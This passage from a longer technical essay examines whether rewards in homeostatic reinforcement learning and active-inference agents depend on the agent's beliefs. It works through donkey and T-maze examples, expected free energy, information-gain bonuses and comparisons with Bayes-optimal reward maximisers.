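A donkey's body could supply values without consulting its expectations. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from quantities that a body regulates, such as water, glucose and temperature. Each quantity has a current level h and an ideal level h*. The animal's drive D measures how far its whole internal state H is from the ideal:

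D(H) = ( Σ |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The sum runs over the regulated quantities, and n and m are constants. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

When n is 4, m is 2 and only water is out of balance, the drive is the square of the water deficit. One unit of clean water then has the following rewards.

| Water deficit before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
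|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The water is the same in every row, so the external environment does not fix its reward. The donkey's beliefs don't affect the reward either. A donkey with a deficit of 3 earns 5 from a unit of clean water whether or not it expected to find any. If "the state of the world" includes the donkey's body, this is an ordinary fixed reward that fails the test for dependence on belief. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* uses the same formulas to model an animal's appetite for salt.

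Now suppose the contaminated water also pushes the donkey's temperature three units above its ideal level. With a remaining water deficit of 2, the drive after drinking is the square root of 2⁴ + 3⁴, or 9.85, and the reward is −0.85. The reward would be the same on the second day as on the first, when the donkey suspects nothing, because what the donkey learns changes where it drinks but not how the water affects its body.

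An experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate shows how predictions can guide behaviour while the body determines the reward. Each day, researchers gave animals a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the drop, and their temperature fell less and less. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals' prediction of ethanol had triggered the response, but in the model the punishment for overheating depends on the actual temperature. The response weakened over the following sessions without ethanol.

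Keramati and Gutkin also connect their theory to Friston's by proposing that the probability of finding an organism in a bodily state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive in that state. Drive then equals surprise, apart from a constant. These probabilities describe the states a species has evolved to occupy, not what one animal has learned to expect. A donkey in a drought therefore can't reduce its drive by getting used to thirst the way the butterfly got used to the dark.

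Reward in this model is a fall in surprise, so a donkey in perfect condition earns nothing by staying that way. Collecting reward and staying healthy nevertheless come to the same thing over time. If each later reward counts for a fraction γ of the one before, with γ less than 1, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the donkey can increase its total reward only by reducing its later drives, and the nearer ones count more.

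Reward can still depend on what the animal believes, because the body takes time to absorb water while the brain's dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain calculates reward from an estimate of K, based on taste and other sensations in the mouth. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Animals that received the water by mouth learned to peck, while those that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach did not. In the model, the tube water earns no reward because the animal never senses it, although it relieves the deficit just as well.

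Past learning may also shape the estimate. Suppose two donkeys with deficits of 3 each take a drink containing one unit of water. One has learned to associate the taste with a full unit and the other with half a unit. The first donkey's brain calculates a reward of 5, and the second's calculates 9 − 6.25, or 2.75. This signal depends on belief, but it is more than a forecast like the corridor robot's, because the donkey learns from it. The drink lowers both donkeys' drives by 5, however, so the second donkey is wrong about what it does for the body. Keramati and Gutkin prove that reward-seeking keeps an animal healthy, but their proof applies only if such estimates are right on average. They explain the appeal of saccharine, which has no calories, as an overestimate of what it will do for the body.

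## A maze with a cue: paying for information

In many active-inference models, reward depends on the agent's beliefs even when they are accurate, unlike the donkey's belief about its drink. This is because these models score the agent by expected free energy, which rewards it for gaining information. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated animal in a maze in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015).

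The maze has a centre and three arms. Food is in either the upper left or the upper right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. A rat starts in the centre and has two moves. Each move can take it to any of the four places, but it can't leave an upper arm once it has entered. A rat that doesn't know where the food is should use its first move to visit the cue, even though the lower arm has no food and the rat then has only one move left to reach it.

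Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, compare the rat to an owl hunting a field mouse. An owl that has lost track of the mouse does best to fly to a vantage point first. One can't derive that choice from a table of each place's value, because the choice depends on what the owl knows. The corridor robot's choices also depended on what it knew, but its reward for plugging in stayed fixed. We need the formula to see whether the rat's reward is fixed too.

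### Expected free energy, written two ways

To score a plan, the agent predicts which hidden states the plan will lead to, q(s), and which observations it will then receive, q(o). It compares these with its prior preferences over outcomes, C(o). Better plans have lower expected free energy, G, which is

G = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

pragmatic value = Σ q(o) × ln C(o)

epistemic value = Σ q(o) × D( q(s|o), q(s) )

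Pragmatic value is the average log preference of the outcomes the agent expects, the same quantity that made the donkey avoid its trough. Epistemic value is the expected information gain. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the agent would believe after observing o and what it would believe before, so epistemic value measures how far the next observation will move the agent's beliefs on average. It is never negative, and it is zero if the agent is already certain of the hidden state or if the observation is unrelated to that state.

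The same G is also a sum of two costs:

G = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ q(o) × ln( q(o) / C(o) )

ambiguity = Σ q(s) × H(o|s)

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is the entropy the observations would still have if the agent knew the state. Friston and colleagues give a noisy restaurant as an example of an ambiguous place, because what a listener hears is a poor guide to what anyone said.

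The two versions agree because epistemic value also equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. An agent that uses this score can therefore ignore the noisy television that trapped curious agents. Once the agent's model includes the randomness of the channels, all the entropy of what it expects to see is ambiguity, so watching has zero epistemic value.

### The same cue at two levels of confidence

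Suppose the rat's utilities are +2 for food, 0 for reading the cue and −2 for the bad outcome in an upper arm. The cue is always correct, and 90 per cent of the time each upper arm gives the outcome its context predicts. The table scores the rat's first move by −G, so higher is better. The scores leave out the constant that separates utilities from log preferences.

| Belief about the food | First move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Score |
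|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Read the cue | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50/50 | Enter either upper arm | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 90/10 | Read the cue | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 90/10 | Enter the likelier arm | 1.28 | 0.15 | 1.43 |
| 90/10 | Enter the other arm | −1.28 | 0.15 | −1.13 |

When the rat thinks both contexts are equally likely, seeing the cue would remove all its uncertainty, which is worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An upper arm has an average utility of zero, because food and disappointment are equally likely. The rat would also learn about the context by entering the arm, but less reliably. In the other formula, which adds risk and ambiguity, the cue and the arm have the same risk, and the arm scores worse because it has 0.33 nats of ambiguity.

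At 90/10, the rat expects food in the more likely arm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The average utility is then 1.28, and the rat goes straight there. With these numbers, it stops reading the cue once it is about 60 per cent sure of one side.

In the published models, the agent chooses between plans probabilistically. The log probability of a plan is proportional to −G, and a precision parameter determines how strongly the agent favours the best plan. The undecided rat would choose the cue over the two arms 41 per cent of the time at a precision of 1 and 87 per cent of the time at a precision of 8.

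The cue's score falls by half between the two parts of the table, although the maze and the cue are the same. These scores are expected values, but the test for belief-dependent reward requires actual rewards, so suppose both rats read the cue and it points left. The undecided rat gains −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats of information. The rat that was already 90 per cent sure of the left gains only −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. Both rats made the same move in the same maze and saw the same thing, so this reward depends on belief.

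The utility of food, by contrast, is +2 for both rats. The more likely arm scores 1.43 for the more confident rat, instead of 0.37, mainly because that rat has a better estimate of where a fixed reward is. Only the epistemic part of the score passes the test.

If the cue had pointed right, the confident rat would have gained 2.30 nats. When the cue is perfectly reliable, the information gained equals the rat's surprise at the reading. The rat therefore receives more reward from a more surprising reading, even though the theory is about avoiding surprise.

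### What the simulated rat did

Friston and colleagues used the 2015 maze again in 2016, with food in the correct arm 98 per cent of the time and utilities of +3 and −3. The rat already knew how the maze worked and had to learn only where the food tended to be, by keeping a count for each side. The food changed sides at the beginning of the 32 trials and then stayed in one arm.

For the first 20 trials, the rat read the cue and then went to the arm it indicated. On trial 12 it found no food there, and it became less certain which plan it was following. After trial 20 it went straight to the food. It had begun with a count of eight for each side, so its confidence in the usual side was only around 75 per cent when it made this change. Its average utility then rose, because a rat that skips the cue spends both moves with the food instead of one.

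The rat's decisions also became faster. In *Active Inference: A Process Theory* (2017), Friston and colleagues explain that the agent stops evaluating plans whose relative probability falls to 1/128 or less, so a confident agent has fewer plans to consider. Changes in the model's precision resembled the activity of dopamine neurons in conditioning experiments. At first the large response came when the rat reached the food, and a response to the cue emerged over repeated trials.

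These results show that one score can make an agent gather information while it needs to and then stop, without a separate rule for when to explore. They don't show that the agent needs a reward for information, since an ordinary reward maximiser that planned both moves would also read the cue when it was undecided. They also don't show whether real rats compute anything like G.

### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

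Many designers of artificial agents add an exploration bonus by hand, as Berseth and colleagues did in the haunted house. Supporters of active inference have claimed that their approach has an advantage because its epistemic term seems to come from the free-energy principle itself.

The 2015 paper argued for this by *reductio ad absurdum*. Anything that persists must minimise its free energy, including through the plans it chooses. An agent must therefore believe that it will choose plans that keep its free energy low. If it believed otherwise, it would choose other plans and would not minimise its free energy, contrary to the assumption. Because the future is uncertain, the agent can minimise only the free energy it expects.

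Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object to the last step. Even if an agent must minimise its future free energy on average, it doesn't follow that this average is G. They wrote down what they consider the natural extension of free energy to a future observation and compared it with G:

free energy of the future = Σ q(o, s) × ( ln q(s|o) − ln C(o, s) )

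expected free energy = Σ q(o, s) × ( ln q(s) − ln C(o, s) )

Here C(o, s) is the agent's model after its preferences have biased it towards good outcomes. The formulas differ only in the belief they use. Ordinary free energy compares the model with the belief the agent has after an observation, and so does the free energy of the future. Expected free energy uses the belief from before the observation. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

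expected free energy = free energy of the future − epistemic value

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is in G "by construction". They add that the free energy of the future is never less than the expected surprise, as one would want from a free energy, while G is normally less than the expected surprise. An agent can therefore reduce G by learning more, without making its observations any less surprising relative to its preferences.

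They also argue that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would avoid information, because the formula splits into an accuracy term and a penalty for changing the agent's beliefs. That claim is a little too strong for the maze. If the rat's preferences concern only outcomes and its inference is exact, the accuracy term rises by as much as the penalty, and the score reduces to average utility. The undecided rat would then be indifferent to the cue rather than averse to it, but would still have no reason to look.

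Whether the information term counts as a reward or a penalty also depends on one's theory of the agent. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, accept that such terms can act as exploration bonuses under certain conditions, but suggest that they can also be read as penalties on a limited agent's information processing.

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing G with the free energy of the expected future. This is the divergence between the states and observations the agent predicts, taken together, and those it prefers. An agent that minimises it tries to make its unbiased forecast match its preferences. If we build the preferences into the model as before, it equals the risk term alone. The table compares the three scores in the same maze, again with signs reversed and the constant dropped.

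| Quantity the rat minimises | Cue at 50/50 | Either arm at 50/50 | Cue at 90/10 | Likelier arm at 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Expected free energy | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.75 |

The replacement has the advantage of becoming ordinary free energy once the observation is known, so an agent can use one quantity for perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues also describe it as a fairly direct substitute for G, but with it the undecided rat would no longer prefer the clear cue to the unreliable arm, because ambiguity doesn't count against the arm. The noisy television could trap this agent too. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their formula draws agents towards less predictable outcomes, and count this as a further incentive to explore.

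### Formulas that only partly agree

Later work has largely accepted that expected free energy is not just free energy in the future. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) say that researchers now recognise the two as very different, and cite papers that discuss the difference, including one from 2023 by Friston and others. They ask whether the versions of G in the literature agree with one another.

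They begin by separating two distributions that earlier papers had often written with the same symbol. The forecast is what the agent thinks will happen, and the target is what it wants to happen. With these they define four versions of expected free energy:

- Risk over observations plus ambiguity, as in the maze.
- Pragmatic value and information gain, also as in the maze.
- Risk over states plus ambiguity, where the agent compares the hidden states it predicts with those it prefers.
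- Expected energy and entropy, where the agent favours plans that fit its target while keeping a wide variety of states within reach.

The two versions from the maze are equal to each other, and so are the other two, but the second pair can have a higher value. Champion and colleagues found a published justification only for risk over states, in the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which assumes that an agent aims to reach its preferred states. The information-gain version can't be derived from that assumption, because it is only a lower bound on the risk-over-states version, and lowering a bound need not lower the quantity it bounds. All four versions can be recovered by starting from risk over observations instead, but nobody has derived that starting point from first principles.

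Linking all four also restricts what an agent may want, because the target must have the same relation between states and observations as the agent's model of the world. One of Champion and colleagues' examples has two states, each of which produces its usual observation 60 per cent of the time. An agent that wants one observation 80 per cent of the time would need to want the two states with probabilities of 2 and −1, which is impossible.

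The rat in the worked example breaks this rule. Even if it always chose the correct arm, it would find food only nine times as often as disappointment. Its utilities make food e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as disappointment, and no preferences over places could produce that ratio. The 2016 simulation breaks the rule too, because its best arm gives odds of 49 to 1 and its preferences require about 403 to 1. The simulations still work because they use preferences over observations and never need matching preferences over states. Champion and colleagues say that coherent active-inference programs exist. The difficulty would arise for an agent that used both kinds of preference at once, or for a theorist who treated the formulas as interchangeable.

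Friston and others have tried to derive the score from physics instead. As Champion and colleagues describe it, their 2023 argument covers systems with almost no random fluctuations, in which each state produces its own distinct observation. The four versions coincide in such a system, but it has almost no ambiguity, so the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and his colleagues still keep the term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. A rat in such a world would know where the food was as soon as it looked around, so it would have no use for a cue.

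### Putting curiosity into the model

Another approach keeps ordinary variational free energy and changes the agent's model. It belongs to a tradition called planning as inference, in which an agent assumes it will reach its goal and works out which actions would make that likely. This assumption can make the agent too optimistic. A rat that assumes it will find food can infer that the food must be in whichever arm it enters, and therefore that it doesn't need the cue.

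*Generalised free energy and active inference* had already altered the objective by including future observations among the things the agent has beliefs about. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, instead add three "epistemic priors" to the model. These make a plan more probable in advance if it leaves many states open, a state more probable if it produces clear observations, and a combination of state and observation more probable if it would teach the agent about its model's parameters. (Their version of G includes a novelty term for this last kind of learning. A rat that didn't know how reliable the cue was could gain novelty by testing it.)

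With these priors in place, Nuijten and colleagues prove that

F = average G of the agent's plans + complexity + constant

where complexity is the cost of moving beliefs away from the original model. An agent that minimises this F therefore favours plans with low expected free energy, though it also has to take the complexity into account.

This form suits message passing, which breaks a model into small connected parts. Each part sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about the variables they share, and the agent combines the summaries into beliefs. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) notes that the standard version gives exact answers when the connections contain no loops. The agent can then avoid listing and scoring every possible plan. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) tested such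 agents on two grids, one with random movements and one that the agent could see only in part. They report that these agents consistently outperformed agents that lacked the incentive to explore that epistemic priors provide.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), an earlier paper with the same title as the proof, concludes that this approach restores the theory's alignment with the free-energy principle. It does so in one respect, because planning and perception now minimise the same kind of quantity, but the curiosity comes from the added priors. Based on their experiments, which include a version of the T-maze, Nuijten and colleagues call those priors both necessary and sufficient for information-seeking. This supports Millidge and colleagues' claim that free energy alone does not produce information-seeking.

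The epistemic priors are also unusual because the agent has to calculate them from its current beliefs about what its plans will lead to. The argument from the free-energy principle is incomplete without an explanation of why anything that persists must have a model containing these priors. The construction also needs a correction for planning over policies, because variational free energy otherwise rewards an agent for choosing its actions more randomly. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which extends the method to agents that learn their model's parameters, adds this correction.

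### What depends on a derivation

Without a derivation, the fact that a creature persists doesn't show that it must be curious. The designers would have added the rat's interest in the cue, like any other exploration bonus. The model might still describe animals well, but the evidence for that would have to come from animals.

The relative weight of food and information would also need a separate defence. Expected free energy counts one nat of information as equal to one nat of preference. If a designer doubled the weight on information, the rat in the worked example would keep reading the cue until it was about 69 per cent sure of one side, instead of 60. Without a derivation, a designer can choose the weight to suit the task, and a psychologist can fit it to behaviour, but neither can claim that the free-energy principle makes equal weighting correct.

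The formula would still be usable. Millidge and colleagues say their results are not a direct argument against using expected free energy as an objective, and they leave open whether the continuous-time version of the theory might explain where it comes from. The argument that living things keep their surprise low would also be unaffected, because it isn't about how they score their plans. The cue would still be worth less to a rat that already knew where the food was, whether the rat's curiosity was derived from a theorem or added by a programmer.

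## The maze agent rewritten as a reward maximiser

In the same maze, the undecided rat expected 0.69 nats of reward from reading the cue and the confident rat expected 0.33. Critics of active inference take this to show that the environment does not fix such an agent's reward. A defender could answer that every agent's forecasts change as it learns, so the rat may be an ordinary reward maximiser described in unusual terms. Wei put active inference agents and reward maximisers into the same mathematical form, so we can identify which part of the rat's score an ordinary reward could replace.

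### Beliefs in place of states

If we treat a POMDP agent's belief as the state, the problem becomes an MDP, called a belief MDP. The rat's belief is a single number p, the probability it assigns to the food being on the left. Reading the cue moves p to 1 or 0. Only what the cue shows is random, because Bayes' rule then determines the new belief.

The belief MDP of an ordinary POMDP has a reward that averages fixed payments, with the agent's beliefs as the weights. Wei uses the term more broadly, for any MDP defined on beliefs, and points out that some of these do not correspond to any POMDP. In this broader sense, expected free energy has a belief MDP too. Its reward for taking action a with belief b is

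R(b, a) = Σ q(o) × ln C(o) + IG(b, a)

The sum is the pragmatic value and IG is the epistemic value (expected information gain), so R is the score −G for a single move.

The preference part is linear in the belief, because we can rewrite it as

Σ q(o) × ln C(o) = Σ b(s) × u(s, a)

where u(s, a) is the average log preference of what the action would bring in state s. With the worked example's utilities of +2 and −2, entering the left arm is worth 1.6 on average when the food is on the left and −1.6 when it is on the right. These are fixed payments, and the rat's belief affects only how it weights them.

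### A proof with the cue

The information part behaves differently. The table compares the preference part for entering the left arm with the information part for reading the cue.

| Probability that the food is on the left | Left arm: preference part | Cue: information part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0 |

If the information part were also an average of fixed rewards, with the cue giving x when the food is on the left and y when it is on the right, a rat with belief p would expect px + (1 − p)y. A rat that is certain of either side learns nothing from the cue, so x and y must both be 0. An undecided rat should then expect 0 as well, but it expects 0.69, so no pair of fixed rewards can produce the right-hand column. Making the reward depend on the cue's reading wouldn't help, because the rewards would still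 average out to one number for each side.

The same argument applies to any observation that might change an undecided agent's beliefs. Wei proves that information gain is concave in the belief, so the information gain for a mixture of two beliefs is at least the average of the gains for each.

Fixed rewards cannot always reproduce the rat's choices, even though different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the food has been removed, the rat has one move left, and reading the cue carries a penalty of 0.2. A rat that values information reads the cue unless it is more than about 95 per cent sure of one side, in which case it stays put. But if a rat with fixed rewards prefers to stay put when certain of either side, it also prefers to stay put when undecided, because its expected reward for each action is an average of the rewards for the two sides.

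### Why an ordinary rat reads the cue too

An ordinary reward maximiser with two moves in a maze that contains food has a good reason to read the cue. The Bayes-optimal policy collects the most reward on average, given what the agent can know at each step. A rat that goes straight to the left arm spends both moves there and expects 2 × (3.2p − 1.6), where p is its probability that the food is on the left. A rat that reads the cue first has only one move left for the food but always picks the better arm, so it expects 1.6. The two plans are equally good when p is 0.75, so a rat that cares only about food should read the cue first unless it is already at least 75 per cent sure of one side.

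This rat's beliefs strongly affect what it does, but they don't change the reward for doing it. Finding food earns it a reward of 2 whether or not it expected to find any, and reading the cue earns it nothing.

The cue is still valuable to this rat. Wei measures that value as the amount of reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved, a definition the decision theorist Ronald Howard proposed in 1966. With one move left for the food, the cue is worth 1.6 to an undecided rat and 0.32 to one that is 90 per cent sure.

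All of this value comes from the food. Doubling the utilities in the upper arms makes the cue worth 3.2 to the undecided rat, and removing the food makes it worthless. The cue's information gain is 0.69 nats in every case. A sign showing whether it was raining outside would be worthless to the ordinary rat. But if the other rat's model included the weather, with a 50% probability of rain, the sign would be worth 0.69 nats to it, as much as the cue.

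### How close the information bonus comes

Wei asks whether information gain can substitute for Howard's value. The standard active-inference agent needs a substitute because, although it updates its beliefs once it has read the cue, it plans as though it will learn nothing on the way. It can score "cue, then left arm" and "cue, then right arm", but not "cue, then whichever arm the cue indicates". An agent that planned this way and cared only about food would have no reason to visit the cue, and the information bonus provides one.

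The main theorem puts an upper limit on how much reward each agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy:

naive agent's loss ≤ A + (K + 1) × γ × Rmax × I / (1 − γ)²

active-inference agent's loss ≤ the same limit − (K + 1) × I / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount applied to later rewards, Rmax is the size of the largest reward, and I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. K is an upper limit on how much more often these agents encounter any situation than the optimal policy does, and A accounts for other differences in their choices.

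The theorem depends on strong assumptions. An observation must, on average, improve the agent's prospects of reward by at least as much as it reduces what remains to be learned. The active-inference agent's choices must also be at least as close to optimal as the naive agent's, by one of the measures in the proof. Wei considers the second assumption reasonable because the bonus encourages information-seeking, but a sceptic would want part of it proved.

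Every step must also offer at least 2 nats of information, partly because the proof replaces the square root of 2 × IG with IG, which is valid only when IG is at least 2. A belief about N states can contain at most ln N nats of uncertainty, so the world needs at least eight hidden states, and the state must keep changing or the agent will run out of things to learn. The maze offers at most 0.69 nats and nothing after the cue, so the theorem does not apply to it. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many problems the uncertainty soon disappears, leaving little difference between the policies.

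The upper limits on loss are also very loose. If γ is 0.9, Rmax is 2, K is 1 and I is 2, the bonus lowers the limit from 720 to 680, leaving out A. But when each reward lies between −2 and 2, the discounted total lies between −20 and 20, so no policy can lose more than 40. Reducing the upper limit on an agent's loss also does not prove that the agent loses less.

The bonus's effect is clearer in the maze itself. The table also includes sophisticated inference, a recursive form of active inference that Friston and others introduced in 2021. An agent using it expects to update its beliefs along the way and choose its later moves accordingly. All four agents in the table plan both moves.

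| Agent | Reads the cue until it is this sure of one side |
|---|---|
| Naive, food only | Never, except as a tie at 50 per cent |
| Standard active inference | 60 per cent |
| Bayes-optimal, food only | 75 per cent |
| Recursive active inference | 77 per cent |

The bonus moves the standard agent less than halfway from the naive policy to the optimal one. At 70 per cent it still goes straight to an arm, expecting 1.28 from the food, when reading the cue would bring 1.6. The recursive agent slightly overvalues the cue. At 76 per cent it reads the cue for 1.6, although going straight to an arm would bring 1.66. Its planning already fully accounts for how the cue will help it find food, and the information bonus then rewards it for the cue again.

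### How strong the preferences must be

A designer can weaken the bonus by making the preferences stronger. If the designer multiplies every reward by λ before turning it into a preference, Wei shows that the agent's score becomes proportional to

expected reward + (1/λ) × information gain

The strength of the preferences therefore also sets the weight on exploration. If λ is one quarter, food is worth +0.5 and the bad outcome −0.5, and the recursive rat keeps reading the cue until it is 83 per cent sure. The ordinary rat still stops at 75 per cent, because multiplying all its rewards by the same number doesn't change which plan gives the most reward. Wei warns that with a low λ, information may leave the agent "distracted" from its task, depending on how much there is to learn in the environment.

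Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, studied what happens when λ, which they call β, grows without limit. They proved that the standard scheme then maximises reward when the agent plans a single step, but not in general when it plans further ahead. In the same limit, the recursive scheme maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results require the agent to know how its actions change the world and to infer hidden states exactly. The published recursive scheme generally infers them approximately, so its performance in practice depends on how accurate those inferences are.

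The two-move maze shows why the standard scheme fails beyond one step. With extremely strong preferences, the standard rat behaves like the naive rat and reads the cue only to break an exact tie. The recursive rat correctly reads the cue until it is 75 per cent sure.

In this limit, information gain can decide only between plans that bring equal reward. So active inference becomes reward maximisation when the belief-dependent part of its score can no longer outweigh a difference in reward, as the critics would expect. But Da Costa and colleagues do not regard reward maximisation as the only sensible standard, and they cite evidence that people also explore and keep their options open.

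Cooper and Velasquez argue that designers don't need to tune the weight on information, because the theory sets it to 1 when both parts of the score are in nats. They tested this on recursive agents that could give up some reward to make noisy observations before committing themselves. In one task, an agent had to pull one of four levers. The best lever gave a reward of 10 and the others gave 1. Inspecting a lever reduced the agent's reward by 0.5 and gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Every agent in the table planned two steps ahead.

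| Weight on information | Chose the best lever | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 5.65 |
| 1 | 87.3% | 6.27 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 3.78 |

An agent that plans only two steps ahead misses much of the benefit of a series of inspections, and a moderate bonus makes up for this. With a weight of 100, the agent made about 12 inspections per episode, which used up much of the reward it won.

Cooper and Velasquez generated 100 two-state problems at random and found that a weight of 1 was near-optimal for reward in 9 per cent of them when the agent planned one step ahead, and in 32 per cent when it planned three. They advise against the method when the penalty for a wrong answer is about as large as the reward for a right one, because the agent then explores too much. The designer must also still choose the scale of the rewards, since they go straight into the score. If the designer multiplied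 every reward and penalty in the lever task by ten, information would count for a tenth as much relative to reward, even though its weight would still be 1.

### What the objection costs

Suppose two rats read the same cue pointing left, and both then find food there. The undecided rat earns 0.69 for the information and 2 for the food, or 2.69 in total. The rat that was already 90 per cent sure earns only 0.11 for the information, or 2.11 in total. The rats did the same things, but the one that knew less at the start scored higher, so we can't use the agents' own scores to decide which is better at the task. Wei and Cooper and Velasquez both compare their agents on task reward alone.

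The advantage of starting out ignorant is limited. If the hidden state never changes and later rewards aren't discounted, an agent's expected information gains add up to its initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty it expects to have at the end, so it can't keep earning reward by learning the same fact again. But its initial uncertainty, which differs between agents, still limits how much reward it can earn this way.

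Goals also become harder to specify, because the designer has to know what there is to learn, and where, before choosing numbers that will make the agent pursue the intended goal. In the maze example, a weight of about 2.9 on information would make the standard rat stop reading the cue once it is 75 per cent sure, as the Bayes-optimal rat does. If each upper arm gave its usual outcome every time instead of nine times in ten, the Bayes-optimal rat would still read the cue until it was 75 per cent sure. But entering an arm would then be as informative as reading the cue, so no weight on information would send the standard rat to the cue once it favoured one arm even slightly.

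Finally, the reward changes as the agent learns. As a rat becomes familiar with its maze, it earns less and less reward from the cue but finds more food. Someone watching only its score from the cue might conclude that the rat was getting worse. To check, they would have to record food and information separately, and would then be judging the rat by an ordinary reward.

### Rewards computed inside the agent

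One reply is that reinforcement learning has the same feature, because real animals do not receive rewards from outside. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* notes that processes in an animal's brain determine its reward signals by monitoring its internal state as well as the world, and concludes that "the critic is in an animal's head." On this view, the learning agent is only part of the animal, and the rest of the animal is part of the agent's environment.

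This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a proper reward must come from outside the body. But where the reward is computed doesn't determine whether it depends on belief. An engineer could put the charger's meter inside the corridor robot, and it would still register 1 in the right square and 0 elsewhere. Likewise, the thirsty donkey's body determines what a drink is worth, whatever the donkey expects.

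The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treats the computation of reward as external to the agent for a different reason. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* quotes its explanation that the reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Information gain partly meets this condition. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't simply decide to find the cue informative, but what it learns changes how informative the cue is.

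In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) observe that the standard theory leaves the source of rewards unspecified, and they propose an evolutionary framework for it. Such a framework could explain why an animal would have a belief-dependent reward like curiosity. It would also let us judge that reward by a separate standard, such as how many young a curious rat raises, which is a fact about the world rather than about the rat's beliefs.

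The comparison with reinforcement learning shows that the objection applies just as well to a reinforcement learner with a curiosity bonus as to an active inference agent.

### When knowledge is the goal

Araya-López and colleagues consider the view that an ordinary POMDP with a suitable final reward should be enough, because information is always a means to something else. This works for medical diagnosis, where the designer can reward the correct final guess, but less well when the designer has separated gathering information from acting on it. Someone who sends a robot to explore an area may not know what it will find or what anyone should do about it, and so can't assign a reward to each discovery.

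In such cases a belief-dependent reward expresses what the designer wants, which may even be more uncertainty. In privacy-preserving control, for example, the aim is to act without revealing too much, and Molloy gives a reward that increases as beliefs get closer to assigning every state the same probability.

These problems are harder to solve than ordinary POMDPs, but researchers have made progress. The original convexity theorem of Araya-López and colleagues covers rewards for certainty, which are highest when the agent knows the state, but not rewards for information gain, which are highest when the agent has most to learn. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, describe a planner that accepts any belief-dependent reward and prove that it converges when the reward is continuous. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025)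 extends such planning to continuous spaces, with results that improve the longer the planner runs.

Molloy proved in 2026 that for a broad class of belief-dependent rewards, a small change in belief can change the value of the agent's situation only by a limited amount. Planners can use such limits to bound their errors. For problems without a time limit, earlier results required a discount factor below 0.5, meaning that a reward lost more than half its weight with each step of delay. The new result holds for any discount factor below 1. It does not apply directly to entropy, whose slope grows without limit as the belief approaches certainty, but a designer can approximate entropy as closely as needed with a reward the result covers.

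Belief-dependent rewards are therefore well defined, and planners can work with them. This answers the objection that they are incoherent, but they still have drawbacks. The owner of a surveillance robot has chosen to reward it for gaining knowledge and can decide how large that reward is. With expected free energy, someone who wanted the agent only to find food gets one that also pursues information.

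Economists also study utility that depends on beliefs. A patient waiting for a test result may suffer from dread while her health stays the same, and a football fan may enjoy a recorded match less after hearing the score. Such preferences are common and coherent, so belief-dependence is not a defect in itself. But it does make evaluation harder. If relief from dread counts as a benefit, a false reassurance benefits the patient for as long as she believes it, and whoever evaluates the outcome has to decide whether to count that benefit.

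### Counting beliefs as part of the state

Another reply is that the mathematics is right but the reward doesn't change. R(b, a) is a fixed function and only its input changes, just as the reward from the charger depends on the robot's position. The SMiRL agents had a fixed reward in this sense once their designers added the density model to the state, and every agent scored by expected free energy has one in the belief MDP.

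This is correct, and it lets researchers apply proofs and algorithms written for ordinary MDPs. It also provides a limited common standard, since two agents with the same function and the same belief get the same reward for the same action. But the undecided rat and the confident rat also share this function, and the undecided rat still scored higher even though it knew less.

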